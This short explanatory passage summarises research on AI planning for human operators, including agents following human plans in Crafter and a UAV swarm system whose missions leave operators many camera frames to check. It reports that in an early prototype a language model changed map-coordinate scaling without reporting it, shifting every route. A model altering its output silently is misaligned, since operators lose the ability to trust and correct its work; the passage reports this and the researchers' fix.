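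Paglieri and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their agents could follow plans written by people to do things the agents could not do alone, such as collecting diamonds in Crafter. The researchers didn't test how often a person should step in.

Easier planning may leave the operator with more to check. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns one sentence from an operator into routes for up to five UAVs. The system located the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 simulated missions. But a typical mission sent back 37 camera frames for the operator to check, and in a typical wildfire mission only a little over half of the frames showed the fire.

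Plans can also contain errors that are hard to spot. In an early prototype, a language model changed the scale of the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route, so Sautenkov and colleagues moved route calculations into fixed code. Their work had no human participants, but they plan to study whether operators notice such errors and how much work checking takes.
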